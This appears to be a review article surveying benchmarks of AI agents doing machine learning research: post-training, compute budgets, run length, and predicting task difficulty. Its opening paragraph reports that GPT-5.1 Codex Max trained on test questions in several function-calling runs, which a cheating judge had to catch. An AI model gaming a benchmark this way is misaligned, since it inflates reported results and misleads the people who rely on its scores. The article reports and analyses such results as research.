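Agents can match or beat a company's own model on some targets, even though each experiment is expensive. In March, for example, Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's official version scores 67%. The same agent also trained on test questions in function-calling runs for three of the four base models. Runs that a judge flags for cheating receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% is valid only if the judge was right to pass that run.

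The comparison also favours the agents because they train a model for one test, while a company trains its model for many uses. But official training takes thousands of GPU-hours, and the agent has only ten.

Much of the early progress was easy. Base models often fail because they put a correct answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt can fix this without any training. With these examples, the untrained models averaged 45.0% on school mathematics and 31.5% on coding, while the models Opus 4.6 trained scored 41.0% and 24.7%. Function calling was the clear exception, where untrained models given examples scored only 1.7% and the models Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9%.

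Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points over three runs. One run near 90% and two near zero would produce those figures. Some of the spread may come from penalties for cheating rather than from training noise.

When experiments take hours, one bad plan can use up much of an agent's time, as happened in a run by Claude Opus 4.5. The agent started training Gemma-3-4B on about 203,000 coding examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, and then it hit a time limit and stopped. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training and scored 28.7% on the coding test. Another round of training raised the score to 37.3%. With two-minute experiments, the same mistake would have wasted little time.

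The time experiments take may also have influenced which methods agents tried. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to generate many answers to learn from, but agents may also have chosen fine-tuning because it is more familiar. According to Rank and colleagues, catching up with the official models will probably require reinforcement learning, new methods or learning from stronger models.

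Agents look less capable in speed contests, though this evidence is older. In the 2025 NanoGPT Speedrunning Benchmark, agents tried to reproduce people's speedups in training a small language model. Rank and colleagues report that the best agents recovered 46% of the human speedup, even with hints.

### Small experiments as a guide to large ones

Researchers often reduce costs by testing an idea on a small model first. Lyu and colleagues tested how well agents do this with five tasks on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model.

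In their ordinary setup, an agent can make three full training runs with a model of 345 million parameters. For this experiment, they turned the computing power of the first two runs into a budget that the agent could divide up. It could choose among four model sizes from 51 million to 345 million parameters, set the amount of training text and run up to 20 tests. They measured the cost of a test as:

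cost = number of parameters × number of training tokens

If each test of the smallest model used as much text as a full run, the budget would cover 13 tests. If the agent instead cut the text in proportion to the model's size, it could run all 20 tests with most of the budget left.

Most agents did worse with this freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used the budget at an accelerating rate and still did worse. The new rules did not force the agents into a worse plan, since they could still have used the budget for two full-size runs, as before. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents' weak judgement about experiments.

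That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment covers only five tasks, and part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. In the ordinary setup, an agent can submit the best of three full-size results. An agent that uses its budget on small models has fewer full-size results to choose from, so its final score may be lower even if its experiments were sensible.

Another way to save money is to make the test cheaper. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, asked nine agents to build low-cost tests that would rank language models in the same order as 14 expensive benchmarks. The best test, which was also the cheapest to run, put about 75% of pairs of models in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The highest possible score was 91%, because the expensive benchmarks disagreed with one another. These tests compared different models, though. Versions of the same model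 before and after a small change would usually be much closer in performance and harder to rank.

### More search on cheap tasks

If a shortage of trials were the main obstacle, agents should keep improving when trials take little time. Lyu and colleagues tested this on tasks that are quick to score. In three experiments, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many independent first attempts, gave it more rounds of experiments, or used it in OpenEvolve, a program that keeps a population of solutions and repeatedly modifies the best ones. In a fourth, they trained a smaller Qwen model on the results of its own attempts.

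More attempts and rounds often raised the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep learning task, agents never matched the strongest human method, even with extra search.

The other two approaches had a different problem. Lyu and colleagues hid one of each task's three settings from the system. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, while the score on the hidden one fell. The search had found solutions that suited the visible settings but worked less well elsewhere.

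Ordinary revision did not have this effect. In the main experiments, agents ran at most three tests, and for most models the difference between familiar and unfamiliar settings shrank as the agents worked. The danger seems to come from a long search guided by too few kinds of data. Experiments that use few resources make such a search possible.

### Longer runs or more attempts

The same number of hours can be split into a few long runs or many short ones. In DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues compared four runs of up to six hours with two of up to twelve, a total of up to 24 hours per task in each case.

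| Model and scaffold | Success rate, six-hour limit | Success rate, twelve-hour limit | Average hours used, six-hour limit | Average hours used, twelve-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in a larger share of runs under the longer limit, but it succeeded at least once on fewer tasks, 27 instead of 30. Moukpe and colleagues point out that run length and the number of attempts changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer runs.

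Comparing equal numbers of attempts can remove part of this problem. Judging by its success counts, GPT-5 would have succeeded at least once on about 22 or 23 tasks if it had made only two of its four six-hour runs on each, compared with 27 tasks in two twelve-hour runs. Its coverage was therefore lower under the longer limit because it had fewer attempts.

Extra working time may not explain GPT-5's higher success rate under the twelve-hour limit, because its average run lasted 3.4 hours and would have fitted within six. Some runs may have needed more than six hours, or the agent may have planned differently when it had more time. Claude's results with ARG are even harder to attribute to extra working time, because Claude stopped sooner under the longer limit.

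Other agents also leave time unused. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, while Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. They tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped before ten hours.

Human experts have gained more from extra time than AI agents have, at least in older tests. Nathani and colleagues summarise RE-Bench, METR's 2024 comparison of agents and human experts on seven machine learning tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found early gains quickly but got less from each additional hour.

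### Costly successes and cheap failures

If the cost of an experiment were a strong predictor, agents should beat the baseline less often as running times rise. The 2024 results from MLGym do not follow that pattern:

| Baseline's running time | Tasks | Cases where a model beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Three games, 3-SAT | 20 of 20 |
| 7 to 10 minutes | Image captioning, house prices, Fashion-MNIST | 12 of 15 |
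| 15 minutes | CIFAR-10, three reinforcement learning tasks | 15 of 20 |
| 20 to 22 minutes | Language modelling, MNLI | 9 of 10 |

Agents did best on the tasks with the shortest running times, but the tasks with the longest came next. Every model beat the baseline on MNLI, which is the slowest to run, while only two beat the captioning baseline, which takes seven minutes. The baselines for CIFAR-10 and the reinforcement learning tasks are equally slow, yet all five models improved on the CIFAR-10 baseline and a third of the attempts at the reinforcement learning tasks failed. These running times cover a narrow range, so the table provides little evidence about experiments that take hours.

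Larger tasks provide counterexamples too. In MLRC-Bench, agents did best on rainfall prediction, even though its baseline is slow. In MLS-Bench, the best agent's average on language model tasks matched the human reference, even though these models take a lot of compute to train. PostTrainBench gives every target the same ten hours and GPU, but Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on function calling and 9% on creative writing.

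Experiments that take little compute often don't help an agent beat a strong method. Networks for the small CIFAR photographs train quickly, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4 ever beat the published results on any of DeltaML-Bench's three CIFAR tasks. A large budget was not enough either when Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method.

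## Predicting success from task features

None of the features examined so far reliably predicts an agent's success by itself, but several together might do better. Studies from 2026 have tested how well statistical models can predict success from what is known about a task. Most of the evidence concerns tasks that an agent either passes or fails, usually in programming. There is much less evidence on how close an agent will come to the best human solution.

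### Predicting difficulty from a description

In the broadest study, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected agents' results on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including MLE-bench and RE-Bench. The tasks cover fields such as programming, mathematics and web browsing.

They first calculated how difficult each task had been for agents, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives every agent an ability θ and every task a difficulty β, and finds the values that best fit the record of passes and failures:

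chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time.

Krsteski and Meyer then tried to predict each task's difficulty, relative to the rest of its benchmark, without running any agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in writing about the task description. They then ran five small language models on this reasoning and recorded how uncertain the models were about each next token. The full predictor combined this uncertainty with other information, such as the structure of the description.

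The main accuracy measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match. The full predictor scored 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, but only 0.225 on benchmarks it had not seen. A predictor using only the length of the description scored about 0.1.

Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark that the predictor orders correctly. Guessing would get 50%. In a separate comparison of four fitting methods, pairwise accuracy was about 68% on familiar benchmarks and 55% to 60% on unseen ones.

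MLE-bench and RE-Bench have 82 tasks between them, at most 1.6% of the total, so these averages mostly describe other kinds of work.

Large prediction errors can still be useful, because they may point to faulty tasks. The description of one programming task left out necessary information. The predictor rated the task about average for its benchmark, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. A task with leaked answers should instead turn out much easier than predicted. Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with only two tasks, so it is unclear how many faults the method would catch.

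### Predicting results on unseen coding tasks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used more information about each task. A language model graded tasks from four coding benchmarks on features such as how much specialist knowledge they require. It had access to each task's problem statement, code repository, tests and correct solution.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for the brain tumour competition. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their combined predictor scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on unseen tasks from familiar benchmarks. On two benchmarks left out of its training, the best versions scored 0.70 and 0.74.

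These scores overstate how well task features predict success, because the two attempts in a pair often come from different agents. A predictor can rank many pairs correctly using only information about which agents are strong. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. A fairer test is to add Ge and colleagues' task features to a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate, which raised the AUC by 0.06 to 0.12 on familiar benchmarks.

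Ge and colleagues also predicted results for new pairings of known models and scaffolds, with an AUC above 0.92. Their formula adds the model's ability to the scaffold's, which assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. That assumption doesn't fit DeltaML-Bench well. On that benchmark, switching from the Modular scaffold to ARG multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 4.9 and Claude's by about 1.3, although Claude's figures with Modular are doubtful.

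### What makes software issues hard

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 software issues, with an average of 4.8 runs on each. All runs used Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold.

They predicted each issue's pass rate, which is the share of runs on it that succeeded. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in pass rates that the predictions account for. Predicting the overall average for every issue would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. Their best model scored 0.41, and its predictions were off by about 28 percentage points on average.

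The most useful features were how many lines the correct fix deletes, how many separate places it changes and how far apart those places are. The size and layout of the repository also helped. The wording of the issue was almost useless by itself, with an R² of 0.025.

This limits what carries over to research, because an open research problem doesn't come with a correct solution to measure, as a software benchmark does. Even a competition with a known winner may have several good solutions of very different sizes.

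The figure of 0.41 may also be too optimistic for new repositories. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by issue, so many repositories probably appear in both the training and test sets. Their model could have reached 0.41 partly by learning which repositories the agent does well in.

### Variation between repeated runs

In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, the agent succeeded in every run on 49.8% of issues, failed in every run on 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. More runs would probably raise the mixed share, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on an issue still passes five times in a row 59% of the time.

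Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that this randomness explains part of the variation their model missed, but it probably explains only a small part. The average pass rate was 0.593, with a standard deviation of 0.455, so if every issue had five runs, chance would account for only about 4% of the variation. Predicting every issue's true success rate would then give an R² of about 0.95. Most of the variation the model missed comes from differences between issues that the features don't capture.

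*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li et al., 2026) measured the role of chance more directly in 147,002 coding runs by four combinations of model and scaffold. Differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 82% of the variation between runs (the intraclass correlation), so repeated attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome.

A few trial runs can therefore predict success much better than a task description. When Srinivasan and colleagues used half of a task's runs to predict the other half, the AUC was 0.97. Tasks that were easy in one scaffold also tended to be easy in another. For one model, the rank correlation between success rates in two scaffolds was 0.67.

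Even when given the first 20,000 tokens of each run, the predictors had an AUC of about 0.50, roughly chance level, when comparing attempts at the same task. Forecasts can estimate an agent's success rate on a task, but they cannot yet identify the successful runs early on.

### Direct procedures and designs with several steps

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to research. Its 30 main tasks come from published studies of how language models behave. An agent receives a study's question, but not its experimental design or findings, and has to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions.

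The score is based on two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published findings, and recall is the share of those findings that the agent recovered. They are combined as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Agents did better when the procedure was direct. For example, OpenAI's Codex averaged 91.7 out of 100 on the question of how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. An agent can answer this by moving the information around and recording the accuracy each time.

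A study of racial bias in medical predictions required more experimental design. The original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Claude Code scored zero in all three runs, and the best agent averaged 34.2.

Wang and colleagues also rated each task on the number of design steps, the need for controls and the complexity of the analysis. They say they assigned these ratings independently of the agents' results. The table gives the average F1 score at each level and the share of the variation in scores that the three levels explain, calculated from the published results for each task.

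| Agent | Easy (7 tasks) | Medium (12) | Hard (11) | Variation explained, task averages | Variation explained, single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 27.7 | 56% | 27% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 62.6 | 49.1 | 20.9 | 45% | 34% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 61.8 | 38.3 | 22.2 | 44% | 22% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 46.8 | 32.2 | 22.0 | 29% | 10% |

The rating predicts average scores quite well for such a simple label. But the raters presumably knew how the original researchers had answered each question, and raters of an unsolved problem would not have that information.

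Single runs are much harder to predict because scores on the same task can vary widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. On another task, rated easy, its results were consistent with one perfect score and two zeros.

The estimated intraclass correlation for these tasks is about 0.64 for Codex, 0.28 for OpenHands with GPT-5, 0.22 for Claude Code and 0.04 for OpenHands with o4-mini. These are rough estimates from three runs per task, but all four are below the range for coding. A few trial runs may therefore be less informative about research tasks than about software issues. The runs date from August 2025, and newer agents may be more consistent.

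### What carries over to machine learning research

Predictions work better when agents have already attempted similar tasks, and this is the result most likely to carry over to other settings. Someone adding problems to an established benchmark can expect a moderately useful ranking by difficulty, but for a new kind of research problem the ranking may be little better than chance.

A pass-or-fail forecast also doesn't predict how much of the gap an agent closes. Even a perfect one would not distinguish GPT-4o's 47.5 on rainfall prediction from its 12.3 with a human idea, because both are above Zhang and colleagues' 5% threshold. Ge and colleagues' method handles only pass-or-fail results, though they note that versions of item response theory exist for graded scores.

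### Five features and seven tasks

The seven competitions in MLRC-Bench do have graded results, so it is tempting to use them to work out which features matter. The table below codes each task on five features. The coding is a judgement, and another person might reasonably change several entries. It follows these rules:

- A baseline is weak if the top human solution at least tripled its score.
- A solution is known if working code for a suitable standard method is easy to find and adapt.
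- A task has a single objective if improving one part of the result doesn't tend to damage another.
- Development data match if the agent practises on the same kind of data as in the test.
- Experiments are cheap if solutions have a half-hour limit and the baseline is not slow to train.

| Task | Weak baseline | Known solution | Single objective | Matching data | Cheap experiments | Best gap closed |
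|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 47.5 |
| Backdoor recovery | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 39.9 |
| Unlearning | No | No | No | No | Yes | 11.8 |
| Model merging | No | No | No | No | No | 5.0 |
| Product recommendation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| Action localisation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| Few-shot learning | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | −1.1 |

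The columns for weak baseline and single objective are identical, so no analysis of these tasks can separate their effects. Because only rainfall prediction has a known solution, the effect of having one can't be separated from anything else unusual about that task. Backdoor recovery, product recommendation and action localisation have the same five codes, but their results range from 0.8 to 39.9, so something outside the table must explain the difference.

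A standard regression would still produce an answer. Suppose each feature adds a fixed number of points to the gap closed. The best fit is then:

| Feature | Estimated effect | After recoding one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution | +39.7 | −4.5 |
| Matching development data | +8.9 | +40.3 |
| Cheap experiments | +6.8 | −18.9 |
| Weak baseline and single objective together | −6.1 | −18.9 |

Which feature appears to matter most depends on whether product recommendation counts as having a known solution. In the first set of estimates, where it doesn't, having a known solution is the most important feature. The last column counts it as having one, which is defensible because predicting a shopper's next item is a well-studied problem. The effect of a known solution then becomes slightly negative, and matching data becomes the most important feature.

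The estimates are unstable because each depends on very few tasks. In the first fit, the effect of cheap experiments is just the difference between unlearning (11.8) and model merging (5.0). Using the average of the seven configurations instead of the best one changes it from +6.8 to −12.4, mainly because Claude failed on unlearning.

### A study that could separate the features

Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, and the seven tasks cover only five of those combinations. Adding more competitions would help, but the features might still occur together. Creating several versions of the same problem and deliberately varying the features would be better.

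Researchers could take ten problems from different subject areas and vary each one as follows:

- supply either a weak or a strong baseline
- include or withhold a published solution, using models trained before its publication
- score either one goal or two conflicting ones
- take the development data from the same source as the test data or from a different one
- change the size of the training job, so that each experiment takes minutes or hours.

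Sixteen well-chosen versions of each problem, out of the 32 possible, are enough to estimate the effect of each feature and of each pair of features, provided that more complicated interactions are small.

The model, scaffold, total running time and test data should stay the same throughout, and the zero point of the scale should stay fixed when the baseline changes. The number of goals is the hardest feature to vary without changing the problem itself, since unlearning without having to preserve accuracy is a different and much easier problem.

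Each version also needs repeated runs. Running 16 versions of each of ten problems three times would take 480 runs. If scores varied between runs as much as Claude Code's did in FIRE-Bench, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, the estimate of each feature's average effect on these problems would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. At five hours per run on one GPU, the study would take 2,400 GPU-hours, less than the 3,000 Epoch AI gave each agent in its test of inventing a training method.
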